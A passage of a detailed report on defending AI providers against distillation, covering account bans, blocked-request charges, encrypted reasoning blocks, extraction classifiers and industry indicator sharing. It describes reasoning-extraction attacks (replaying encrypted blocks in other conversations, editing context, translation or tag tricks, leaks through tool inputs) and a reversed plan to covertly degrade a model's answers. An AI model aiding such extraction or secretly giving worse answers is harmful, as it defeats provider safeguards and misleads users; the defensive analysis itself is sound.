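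The two ban points are fairly realistic. Alibaba's spring accounts averaged 1,152 exchanges each over the whole campaign. 许 reports that Anthropic has banned some accounts within two hours of the start of an attack. An account working at Alibaba's peak rate would send about 70 requests in that time, and a slower account could survive for longer before reaching 50. The figure of $10 per account is more of a guess, and could be much higher if each account needed a borrowed identity.

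Whether a price of $2.20 per example would deter a lab depends on how many examples it needs. A set of 151 million, the number of exchanges in Alibaba's summer campaign, would cost about $332 million. A set of 150,000 would cost $330,000, which many AI companies could afford. Anthropic's research found that distillation can significantly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these labs collected, so a lab facing higher costs might collect fewer examples and choose them more carefully.

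The model also uses the same cost for every account. In practice, a distiller would first lose the accounts that are easiest to detect, and would learn from the ones that were not banned. The average number of requests before a ban could then rise again, even if the provider changed nothing.

### Charging for blocked requests

A distiller trying to get past a safeguard has to expect many failures. One lab that Anthropic observed tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Claude's safeguards stopped the vast majority, and the lab then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked.

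A summary on longform.social says that in June 2026 Anthropic did not bill for requests that its safeguards blocked before any output, or count them towards rate limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests if the safeguard that blocked them has a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent. It also sets tighter limits for accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning.

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, customers pay when the company's safeguards block a request for Claude's hidden reasoning, for help developing a competing AI model, or for help that could cause biological harm. They don't pay for requests blocked over hacking or other general harms, as long as the block comes before any output. Every blocked request, billed or not, now counts towards the customer's rate limits.

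When a safeguard blocks a request before Claude has written anything, the charge covers only the input tokens. At the prices used above, a blocked 500-token question costs a quarter of a cent, compared with 2 cents for an answered one. At that length, charging for all 12,000 of the lab's tests would have added $30 to its costs.

This table applies the same model to a distiller who gets one usable response in ten requests.

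| The other nine requests | Cost per example, ban after 1,000 | Ban after 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked without charge | $0.12 | $2.02 |
| Blocked, with a charge for the input | $0.14 | $2.04 |
| Answered at full price, but unusable | $0.30 | $2.20 |

Charging for blocked requests adds only about 2 cents to the cost of each example when the distiller sends short questions. It would add much more for long coding sessions, since a blocked request with 100,000 tokens of uncached text would cost $0.50. In both cases, the number of requests an account makes before it is banned has a much larger effect on the cost of each example.

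Tighter limits for repeat offenders could matter more, but only if the provider counts attempts across linked accounts. If 12,000 attempts were spread over 5,000 accounts, each account would average 2.4. An honest developer might make two or three by accident while rewording a prompt, so a limit based only on each account's own record would have to allow that many.

Mistaken charges should add less than about 0.1 per cent to honest customers' bills overall, if fewer than one in 1,000 of their requests is wrongly blocked and a blocked request costs no more than an answered one of the same kind. But the mistakes may not be spread evenly. Anthropic warns that a prompt asking Claude to fill in a "reasoning" field before its answer can trigger the safeguard. A developer whose app sends that prompt with every request could pay for a long run of failures before noticing. Anthropic doesn't recommend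 another model to retry on in these cases, so the developer has to change the prompt.

The provider also loses revenue when it turns distillers away, because they are paying customers. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of such traffic. At Opus 4.8's list prices, a trillion input tokens would bring in $5 million and a trillion output tokens $25 million, though cached text would cost less. Those sums are small compared with Anthropic's quarterly revenue of $17 billion, but a struggling provider might find them harder to give up.

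### When someone else pays

All these calculations assume that the distiller pays the official price, but many don't:

- Resellers commonly charge 70 to 90 per cent less, which would reduce a $0.02 request to between $0.002 and $0.006.
- On a subscription, another request costs nothing until the account reaches its limit.
- The $5 credit that Anthropic gives new API accounts would cover the first 250 requests at $0.02. If Anthropic banned the account before then, the distiller would have paid only for setting it up.
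- With a stolen card, the cardholder may dispute the charge, and then the provider may have to return the money.

A distiller using a stolen API key does not pay the API price, so raising it would only increase the victim's bill. The thief who took METR's key used about $1,200 of credit an hour, enough for 60,000 requests at $0.02 each. If a distiller bought such a key for $10 and used it at that rate for an hour, each request would cost the distiller less than a fiftieth of a cent.

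An attacker who steals a key also gets its owner's limits. An established company on Anthropic's Scale tier can spend up to $200,000 a month, 400 times as much as a company on the Start tier. Limits that grow with a customer's history restrict how much a new fake account can use, but they make a long-standing customer's key more valuable to steal.

Charging for blocked requests penalises the victim when a key is stolen. If a thief uses a company's key to test thousands of ways of extracting Claude's reasoning, the company pays for the failed attempts as well as the successful ones, unless it notices and Anthropic agrees to a refund.

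## Protecting the model's reasoning from extraction

An account that passes every check and stays within its usage limits still receives answers that a distiller can train on. The provider can make those answers less useful by withholding the reasoning trace. The Frontier Model Forum lists the collection of reasoning among the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tested what a distiller loses without the full trace.

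### What a summary leaves out

Many providers show customers a summary of the model's reasoning. The summary shows roughly how the model reached its answer but omits most of the individual steps, including mistakes that the model corrected.

Anthropic trained student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. 许 reports that students trained on the full traces scored 80.4 per cent, and those trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent. The difference is equivalent to 43 problems.

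How much this protects the model's reasoning depends on the student's score before training, which the paper doesn't report. The summaries still gave the student 79 per cent of the improvement that the full traces did if it started at 40 per cent, but only 17 per cent if it started at 70 per cent.

In OpenAI's November comparison, student models given exact traces also did better than those given summaries, though O'Shei doesn't say by how much. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in justifying hidden reasoning, but they reached the same result using different teacher models.

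Hiding the reasoning also disadvantages honest customers. O'Shei objects that they pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to supervise AI agents, because the first sign that an agent has stopped following orders often appears in its reasoning. If customers can't see the reasoning, the agent may do more damage before anyone notices. A summary meets part of this objection, but only if it includes the step where the agent went wrong.

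### How encrypted reasoning leaks

A model often needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task. Claude's API doesn't rely on a stored copy of the conversation, so the customer's program has to send back everything so far with each request. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains how this works with reasoning that the customer isn't supposed to read:

1. The program sends Claude a question, along with any standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of tools that Claude can use.
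2. Claude works out an answer. The API returns the answer with an encrypted record of the reasoning, called a thinking block.
3. When the user asks a follow-up question, the program sends the whole conversation back, including the block.
4. Anthropic's system decrypts the block so that Claude can use the reasoning in its next answer.

The customer can't read the encrypted reasoning block, but Claude can. A distiller who gets Claude to repeat its reasoning in an answer doesn't need to break the encryption.

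Johnson reports that in July 2026 distillers copied encrypted reasoning out of one conversation with an OpenAI model and had the model write it out in plain text in another. OpenAI says the distillers did not break its encryption or get into a database or users' stored conversations. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August. OpenAI has since fixed the bug that let reasoning move between conversations, and it says other companies' models have the same vulnerability.

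Anthropic describes a closely related technique, in which the distiller keeps the thinking block but edits the conversation before it. The changed context could lead Claude to print the reasoning. Anthropic also restricts the transfer of reasoning from its more advanced models to less capable ones, whose safeguards are weaker. According to 许, Anthropic's older models can no longer read newer models' reasoning.

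Encrypting a model's reasoning traces does not stop an attacker from asking the model to write a new explanation. In the campaign Anthropic disclosed in February, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The result may differ from Claude's original reasoning, but it is a worked solution by a strong model. Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's actual reasoning traces in a later phase of its own campaign.

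### Tying reasoning to a conversation and an account

Until recently, anyone with a copy of an encrypted thinking block could use it. Anthropic now makes each block valid only in its intended place, much as device-bound sessions prevent a stolen session token from working on another device.

Preserved thinking ties a block to the conversation that produced it. When a program sends the block back, the API verifies that the system prompt, tools and earlier messages are the same as before. A provider could build such a check from a fingerprint of the conversation,

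h = H(system prompt, tools, messages)

where H is a scrambling formula whose result changes completely if a single character of the text changes. The provider puts h inside the encrypted block. When the block comes back, the provider calculates h again from the conversation that came with it and compares the two. A distiller can't insert a new fingerprint without the provider's secret key. This is a standard design, though Anthropic may use a different one.

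A second restriction ties the block to the account that created it. Accounts in the same parent organisation count as linked and can read each other's blocks. The results below are for Claude Fable 5.2, which has both restrictions.

| What the program sends back | What happens |
|---|---|
| The same conversation, with a new question at the end | Claude sees its earlier reasoning |
| A conversation with an edited earlier message | The API returns an error, or drops the reasoning if the developer has chosen that option |
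| The same conversation, from a linked account | Claude sees its earlier reasoning |
| The same conversation, from an unlinked account | The API drops the reasoning without an error, and Claude answers without it |

OpenAI's API has a similar check on edited conversations. O’Shei says that it automatically drops any reasoning that comes after an edited message.

Some honest developers edit conversations too, usually to shorten them or change the available tools, and Anthropic offers them other ways to do this. Account binding also protects their privacy, since the encrypted reasoning in a leaked transcript may contain private information.

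#### Which accounts and models have these protections

Anthropic introduced preserved thinking in stages, starting with API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026.

| Model | Tied to the conversation, newer accounts | Tied to the conversation, older accounts | Tied to the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | No | Not listed |
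| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | Not listed |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |

Preserved thinking applies to customers on Anthropic's own platform and on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so a distiller can't avoid it by switching platforms.

Anthropic says it began with new accounts because it sees the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse there, which is further evidence that distillers rely mainly on new accounts. Because older accounts are exempt, someone who steals a long-standing customer's API key can still edit conversations with Opus 5.5, and an account merchant could charge more for accounts opened before the cut-off. Anthropic closed this gap on the 5.2 models by applying the rule to everyone.

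#### Moving transcripts out of a banned account

Before account binding, a distiller could collect encrypted reasoning blocks on one account and have Claude reveal their contents through another, even after the first account was banned. On models with account binding, a new account can still send the old conversation, but the API removes the reasoning before Claude sees it.

Suppose a distiller collects 5,000 encrypted blocks through one account over a week and plans to extract the reasoning at the weekend. If Anthropic bans the account on Friday, the distiller can no longer use the blocks, but keeps the questions, the answers, any summaries and any reasoning already turned into plain text. Quick bans therefore become more valuable, because they leave less time for extraction.

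The same rule makes purchased transcripts less useful. A lab such as SenseTime that buys recorded conversations can train on the visible text, but it can't use its own account to get Claude to read the encrypted reasoning. It would need help from the reseller whose account produced the conversation, and Anthropic may have banned that account by then.

Account binding also hinders resellers that switch accounts during a customer's conversation. Each switch to an unlinked account makes the API drop Claude's earlier reasoning, so the next answer may be slower and use more tokens. A reseller can avoid this by keeping each conversation on one account, but then it can't spread a single customer's work across as many accounts.

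Neither restriction stops a distiller from continuing an unedited conversation on the original account and asking for the reasoning. The provider has to recognise that request by its content.

### Classifiers that look for extraction attempts

Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to detect attempts to extract a model's reasoning. Its stated false-positive rate is below 0.1 per cent. 许 reports that Anthropic considers the classifier close to the standard of its safeguards against helping people develop biological weapons. The classifier has blocked several new kinds of attempt, including requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language or to place it inside particular tags.

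许 doesn't explain what each stage does. In systems of this kind, a cheap classifier usually screens everything and a slower, more accurate one examines whatever the first has flagged. The system blocks a request only if both agree, so the rates multiply:

false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

share of attempts caught = d₁ × d₂

Here f₁ is the share of honest requests that the first stage flags, and f₂ is the share of those flagged requests that the second stage confirms. The corresponding shares for extraction attempts are d₁ and d₂. If f₁ were 2 per cent and f₂ were 4 per cent, both invented figures, the system would wrongly block 0.08 per cent of honest requests. Out of a million honest requests, 20,000 would go to the slower classifier and 800 would be blocked. If d₁ were 98 per cent and d₂ were 97 per cent, the system would catch 95 per cent of extraction attempts.

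The published false-positive rate is not enough to judge the classifier, because a classifier that blocked nothing would have a false-positive rate of zero. 许 gives no figure for the share of attempts that Anthropic's classifier catches. Anthropic says its defences together have cut the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract to between a tenth and a hundredth of the earlier level, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

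许 lists Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1 as having the classifier. The list does not include Opus 4.6, the older model that Zhipu's staff turned to when Fable's safeguards hindered them. A distiller would learn less from a weaker model, but that model may still be better than the one being trained.

When a model uses a tool, such as a search engine or a program on the customer's computer, it writes the tool's input. The customer can read this text, so the model could also reveal its reasoning there, even if its final answer contained none. O'Shei says OpenAI's classifiers now scan the text for leaked reasoning before the API returns it.

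#### OpenAI's extraction tests

OpenAI measures its progress with an internal red-teaming benchmark of simulated attacks that try to extract protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation. On average, the attacks succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). The article dates the release of GPT-6 Astra to September. OpenAI had shut down the July campaign by then, so the high success rate against that model suggests that stopping the campaign hadn't dealt with the wider weakness.

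If every attempt had the same chance of success, a distiller would need about two attempts for each trace from GPT-6 Astra and 500 for each from GPT-6.2 Astra. At an illustrative 2 cents per attempt, the cost of a trace would rise from about 4 cents to $10. The distiller would also send 250 times as many suspicious requests for the same amount of data, which would make the accounts easier to detect.

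But success rates may differ widely between techniques. If two techniques out of 1,000 always worked and the rest never did, the average would also be 0.2 per cent, and a distiller who found those two could ignore the others. The lab that tested more than 12,000 requests on Claude was searching in this way. The best technique's success rate, and how long it keeps working before the provider notices, would therefore be more informative than the average.

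### Altering answers to suspected distillers

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to make targeted changes to their responses when they suspect malicious distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers.

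| Change | What a distiller loses | What happens to an honest customer flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A shorter reasoning summary | Some of the steps behind the answer | The answer is the same, but harder to check |
| An announced switch to a weaker model | The stronger model's abilities | The answer may be worse, but the customer knows why |
| A secret reduction in quality | Money, time and possibly the quality of the student | The answer may be worse, and the customer doesn't know |

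Secretly degrading answers appeals to providers because an error message or a ban shows a distiller that the provider has spotted the account, and the distiller can then move to another one. If the answers quietly get worse, the distiller may keep paying for them and put them into a training set.

Anthropic planned something similar for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but aimed it at requests for help developing frontier AI models. Willison (2026) quotes the announcement, which named three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the model's instructions. Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra or existing weights instead of the whole model. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than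 0.1 per cent of organisations.

After researchers objected, Anthropic apologised and promised to send the affected requests visibly to Claude Opus 4.8, according to AI Brief's *Anthropic reverses Claude Fable's invisible anti-distillation guardrail* (2026). AI Brief describes the safeguard as a response to suspected distillation, but the announcement that Willison quotes contradicts this by listing distillation among the areas where Anthropic's interventions were already visible. Even so, a provider could use the same methods against distillers and would face the same objections.

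#### Getting past a distiller's quality checks

Altered answers damage a student model only if they get into its training data. The three US agencies say Chinese labs run elaborate checks for tampering, and even ordinary data cleaning would remove the crudest changes. *The Trace Is the Teacher* (TheSequence, 2026) describes how DeepSeek filtered its own R1 model's reasoning for correctness and readability before using about 800,000 worked solutions to train smaller models. A developer that filters its own model's reasoning would probably filter Claude's too.

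Suppose a provider spoils 20,000 of the 100,000 answers that a distiller collects, and the distiller's checks catch 90 per cent of the spoiled ones. The distiller discards 18,000 answers and keeps 82,000, of which 2,000 (2.4 per cent) are spoiled. That small share might do little harm to the student. The clearer effect is on cost. The distiller has paid for 100,000 answers but keeps only 82,000, so each one kept costs about 22 per cent more, before adding the cost of the checks.

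Tampering is harder to catch when there is no right answer to compare with. A distiller can run code to see whether it works, but can't as easily test whether Claude gave an essay seven out of ten when it deserved eight. DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, and biased grades could push a student model in the wrong direction throughout its training. An honest teacher or employer who uses Claude for marking would find the same bias just as hard to notice.

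#### The risk to honest customers

On a service with 10 million accounts, the detector in the earlier example flagged about two honest customers for each distiller. If the provider blocked every flagged account, the honest customers would notice and could appeal. If it secretly gave those accounts worse answers, some honest customers would put faulty code into their products or rely on bad advice. Few would complain, so the provider would also lose one of its best ways to discover its mistakes.

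*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* raises a similar objection to Anthropic's June plan. The essay argues that frontier AI development has no clear boundary with the rest of AI research, including safety research, and that Anthropic's earlier classifiers often flagged harmless requests. It also points out that Anthropic already had a visible alternative, switching the user to a weaker model and telling them. Researchers who measure a model's abilities have a particular reason to object to secret changes, because their results would describe a model that other customers don't get.

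Secretly weakening the answers sent to an account can hurt innocent people even when the account was correctly flagged. When Moonshot relayed its customers' questions to Claude, a weakened answer would have reached those customers before entering Moonshot's training set. Weakened answers could also harm a dozen programmers who share a resold account with a distiller, or the owner of a hijacked account who is still using it.

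Shortening the reasoning summary carries much less of this risk because the answer stays correct. When the evidence is stronger, the provider can reasonably switch to a weaker model and announce it. The announcement warns the distiller, but it also lets an honest customer challenge the switch or take the work elsewhere. Secretly giving wrong answers is hard to justify unless the provider is confident that no real customer will see them, and it can rarely be confident of that when the pool also carries resold traffic.

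### What distillers can still learn from

Providers can hide a model's reasoning, but customers pay for its answers and need to see them. The same is true of an agent's actions. If Claude fixes a bug on a customer's computer, the computer has to receive the commands to run and the changes to make. A distiller can record all of these and train a student model to act in the same way.

Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, tested how much a student model can learn from a teacher's actions alone. They used AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, and took their first teacher from the open Qwen family so that they could control the students' training data. The actions alone raised a small student's success rate from 7 to 18 per cent and a larger student's from 12 to 25 per cent. Adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised the small student's rate to 35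 per cent. The students could still reason in their own way after this training, although it did not include the teacher's full reasoning.

The researchers then used a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and had access only to its visible outputs and the reasoning summaries its API returns. The small student improved from 7 to 48 per cent on AppWorld and from 3 to 28 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. So a distiller could get a large improvement from material OpenAI gives every customer.

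This is consistent with Anthropic's experiment, in which summaries were worth less than full traces but could still produce a strong student. We can't compare the two SWE-bench scores directly, because the teachers and probably the students were very different. Kopiczko and colleagues had no access to Luna's full reasoning, so they couldn't measure how much better their student would have done with it. Their results still suggest that summaries deserve as much attention as encryption. On AppWorld with the Qwen teacher, the summaries added 17 points to the small student's score, more than the 11 it gained from the actions alone.

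A lab can also keep training the student after distillation. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences that seem to work immediately after distillation fail once the student has had further reinforcement learning. OpenAI's students did have a light round of reinforcement learning, and those trained on the exact traces still performed better. A lab with enough computing power for a much longer round might close more of the gap.

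## Sharing indicators between companies and governments

A reseller that loses its Claude accounts can keep selling access to GPT and Gemini, possibly with the same payment cards and proxies. Anthropic may know which cards and proxies these are, but OpenAI and Google have to find them independently unless Anthropic shares the details. Security teams call these details indicators of compromise. An indicator is evidence, such as a network address, a domain or a payment fingerprint, that marks activity as part of a known attack.

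Companies have shared indicators of spam and hacking for decades, but sharing indicators of distillation is much newer. The companies involved have said little about how it works.

### How an indicator travels

Suppose a provider, Northgate, bans 900 accounts it has linked to one reseller and wants to warn a competitor, Eastbrook. Both companies and all the numbers are invented.

1. Northgate collects what the accounts had in common. It finds 3,000 residential addresses, two throwaway email domains, 40 payment cards, a fixed sentence at the start of many prompts and an unusual version of a coding tool.
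2. It removes customer data. Apart from the fixed sentence, it keeps the prompts to itself, because they may contain the private business of the reseller's customers. It also scrambles the card numbers so that Eastbrook can recognise a card it has already seen without learning any new ones.
3. It labels each item to show who may see it.
4. It converts the list into a standard format called STIX and puts it on a server. Eastbrook's software fetches it using TAXII, a standard method for exchanging such lists.
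5. Eastbrook compares the list with its own records. It finds 70 accounts that use one of the email domains, 12 of which also paid with a listed card. Its staff check the 12 accounts' recent activity before banning them, and keep watching the other 58.
6. Each item expires on a date that Northgate has set, and Eastbrook's software stops using it.

Scrambling card numbers safely is difficult. A typical number has 16 digits, of which the first eight identify the issuer and the last is a check digit calculated from the others. Someone who knows the issuer therefore has only 10 million possible numbers to try, and a computer can scramble them all and find the match within seconds. Adding a secret key protects the list from outsiders, but the company receiving the list needs the key too and could still work out the numbers. A neutral third party could hold the key and do the matching instead.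 The companies could also use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that shows them only the entries both lists contain.

The labels come from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which an international association of security teams called FIRST maintains.

| Label | Who may see the item | Example from Northgate's list |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | The name of a lab employee who may be behind the accounts |
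| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | The scrambled card numbers |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it | The fixed sentence from the prompts |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community | The email domains |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A general description of how the reseller works |

The labels rely on trust, since no software stops someone at Eastbrook from forwarding an item labelled red. A leak could make the whole list useless, because the reseller could learn which sentence had given its accounts away and change it the same day.

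A STIX record holds a pattern to look for, the period when it is valid and an optional confidence score. STIX 2.1, published in 2021, has standard fields for network addresses, domains and files, but none for prompt templates. AI companies would have to agree on an extension before their software could match templates automatically.

### Which indicators last

An indicator is only useful while the reseller still uses the thing it describes. A simple model of how quickly a list goes stale is

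s = 2^(−t ÷ h)

where s is the share of the list still in use after t days, and h is the number of days the reseller takes to replace half of it. The values of h below are invented, but their order reflects how much trouble each item is to change.

| Indicator | Time to replace half | Still in use after a day | After a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential addresses | 6 hours | 6% | 0% |
| Email domains and payment cards | 4 days | 84% | 30% |
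| Prompt templates and client software | 30 days | 98% | 85% |
| The organisation responsible | 2 years | 99.9% | 99% |

Residential IP addresses become outdated fastest because a proxy service can supply a new one for every request. They also belong to other people. NCSC-UK's *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* describes a widespread shift among hackers towards networks of compromised devices, whose owners are also victims. An internet provider may also give a listed address to a different household the next day. If a company keeps blocking the address after that, it stops no distillation and may turn away an innocent customer.

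A reseller has to buy new cards and find new email domains, which takes slightly longer. Just Security notes that the accounts Anthropic banned in the campaigns it disclosed in February were replaced within hours. If the reseller had prepared the replacements in advance, they may well have shared an email domain or card issuer with the banned accounts.

Prompt templates last longer as indicators because changing one means changing the software that produces the training data. Alibaba added the same fixed prompt to every request throughout its spring and summer campaign. Client software is a less reliable indicator because the operators of these campaigns can remove a coding tool's name from their requests, but not the prompt. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that they do remove identifying information.

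The organisation behind a campaign is the indicator that changes most slowly. NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek has been distilling American models since at least late 2024. But a provider can't expect to find the accounts by searching its traffic for that name. The name is mainly useful to investigators, who can look for the lab's subsidiaries, servers and staff.

AI may shorten all these lifetimes except the last. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until they no longer detected it. A reseller could use AI agents in the same way to rewrite templates after every ban, although no provider has reported this.

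Some official indicators are old by the time they are published. According to *CISA warns of new threats targeting US industrial sector*, an advisory on the infostealer LummaC2 covered activity as recent as May 2025, but its indicators dated back to November 2023. A fingerprint of a malicious file will always match that file, so age matters less for malware indicators than for a list of residential proxies, which would be worthless after 18 months.

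### What worked for email

Mail servers have used shared blocklists since the 1990s. When a computer tries to deliver a message, the receiving server looks up the computer's network address on a list kept by an organisation such as Spamhaus. The lookup takes a fraction of a second, so the server can refuse the message before reading it. *An Empirical Study of Spam Traffic and the Use of DNS Black Lists* (Jaeyeon Jung and Emil Sit, 2004) found that 80 per cent of the spam sources identified in traffic to an MIT laboratory were on at least one blocklist.

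In an email feedback loop, the recipient's provider sends a report to the company that sent a message when the recipient marks it as spam. That company can then remove the person from a mailing list or close a spammer's account.

Several conditions helped these systems work, and most are weaker or missing for distillation:

- Recipients report spam, but a distiller's prompts have no recipients who could report them.
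- Home computers rarely need to deliver mail directly to another company's server. Spamhaus can therefore list whole ranges of home addresses without blocking much legitimate mail. An AI company that did this would lose most of its ordinary users.
- Spamhaus doesn't compete with the email companies that use its lists. AI providers compete fiercely with one another, and a list of suspicious customers may reveal something about a rival's business.
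- Legitimate mailing companies want to know about spammers on their systems, because a bad reputation would stop their other customers' mail from arriving. Legitimate routers such as OpenRouter have a similar reason to cooperate, since they need providers to keep accepting their traffic. A transfer station has no such reputation to protect.

Evidence from other threat lists is less encouraging. *A different cup of TI?* (Xander Bouwman, Harm Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the indicators sold by two leading security vendors. Even for 22 attacker groups that both tracked, the average overlap was only 2.5 to 4 per cent. When both listed an indicator, one listed it about a month after the other on average. At the replacement rate in the table above, a reseller would stop using more than 99 per cent of its cards and email domains within that month.

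A low overlap suggests that each list covers only a small part of the activity. If two lists are independent random samples of the same set of indicators, the size of the full set is roughly

N = a × b ÷ m

where a and b are the sizes of the lists and m is the number of entries they share. With two lists of 1,000 and an overlap of 30, N is about 33,000. By combining them, the companies would nearly double what each of them knew, but would still have only 6 per cent of the total. Real lists aren't random samples, since vendors have different customers and methods, so this is only a rough guide.

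Kurt Thomas and colleagues at Google tested something closer to sharing among AI companies in *The Abuse Sharing Economy* (2016). They examined 45 million network addresses used to abuse six Google services, including Gmail and YouTube, over two weeks in April 2015. The average service could have blocked 14 per cent of its abusive traffic by using reports from the others. But blocking every listed address would have produced far too many false positives.

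Google faced no legal barrier to sharing data among its own services, so sharing between competitors might work less well. But AI providers sell very similar products, often to the same resellers. MiniMax's resale service, for example, offers models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. If its operators used the same cards or proxies for both, the overlap could be much higher than between Gmail and YouTube.

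### What AI companies share with each other

The main channel for AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025, all its member companies signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the agreement as limited to major risks to national security and public safety. "Threats" includes attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and members may share technical indicators of those attempts. Distillation through fake accounts seems to fit this definition, although the announcement gives biological weapons and advanced hacking as examples of major risks.

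The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members had shared information in all three categories by February 2026. It mentions collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, but doesn't report how many indicators members exchanged or whether anyone banned an account because of them. The Forum also planned to test sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier AI developers.

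On 6 April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet announced plans to share information about Chinese distillation through the Forum and to report publicly on the attempts they found, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026). FDD calls this a strong first step but argues that wider sharing will need more explicit government oversight.

It isn't clear how much changed in April. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists updates from February and May 2026, with none in between. It still describes the same three categories and doesn't mention distillation. The three companies may have shared information about distillation through the existing channel or set up a separate arrangement within it.

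The Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its director's testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June (Meserole, 2026). This membership is useful because Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the largest cloud platforms and also develop their own models. But xAI isn't a member, although the three US agencies say that Chinese labs also distilled its Grok models. Independent routers aren't members either.

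Some sharing happens outside the Forum. Anthropic says that, "where appropriate", it gave authorities and industry partners intelligence from the cases in its September report. Other companies had also seen some of the operators behind the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February, which helped Anthropic attribute those campaigns.

### What the government has added

In a memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused mainly Chinese organisations of distilling American models on an industrial scale, ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* reports. The administration promised to share information about attacks with companies and help them coordinate their defences. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, welcomed the quick response but found the promised actions underwhelming.

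Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports Kratsios' argument that distilled models might not keep their abilities as companies get better at detecting and limiting distillation. Just Security disagrees, arguing that sharing intelligence helps companies defend themselves but doesn't deter labs that face almost no penalty for trying again. It recommends sanctions instead.

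The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, which followed on 8 September, urges model providers, cloud platforms and routers to compare activity to find campaigns spread across several of them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the advisory doesn't specify who should organise this or what legal protection the companies would get.

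In December, the White House pushed regulators to encourage more voluntary sharing of information about cyber threats in general (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). The government was worried that it didn't know enough about the threats, and Geller warns that the problem could get worse if a key law expires.

#### What a defender can use from the advisory

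The September advisory is labelled TLP:CLEAR, so anyone can share it. WaterISAC's *Joint Advisory* (2026) alerted American water utilities to it two days later. A water company can do little with a warning about distillation, but this shows how quickly existing networks can circulate an official document.

Published accounts of the September advisory describe behaviour to watch for but mention no list of addresses, domains or payment fingerprints, so a security team would have to write its own detection rules. The front page of an October advisory from the FBI, CISA and NSA, *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), links to indicators in two STIX formats, which a team could load into its systems straight away.

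The table uses signs reported by SecureWorld and CyberInsider, a news site.

| Sign in the advisory | What the provider has to decide |
|---|---|
| Traffic on the scale of a large company from a consumer subscription | How much a heavy individual user might send |
| Automated activity round the clock | Which agents and scheduled jobs to exempt |
| One account in use from several network addresses | How many are normal for someone with a phone, a laptop and a VPN |
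| Thousands to millions of questions on one topic | How broad a topic is |
| Similar registration and payment details on accounts that often switch models | How similar the details must be, and how to exempt company accounts |

These decisions determine how many honest customers a rule catches.

The agencies may have had good reasons to leave out technical indicators. Model providers hold most of the account records, and many addresses would have been out of date by publication. A public list of templates or card issuers would also have shown resellers what to change. The agencies could have sent indicators privately to the companies that needed them, but they haven't said whether they did.

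The advisory does give companies a shared vocabulary. It sorts the labs' methods using MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and adds four methods that ATLAS lacks:

- using pooled subscriptions to get round regional restrictions and usage limits
- directing requests through one central system
- removing identifying data automatically
- choosing routes by price

Two providers can use these categories to compare cases without sharing customer records, but software can't match a category the way it can match an address.

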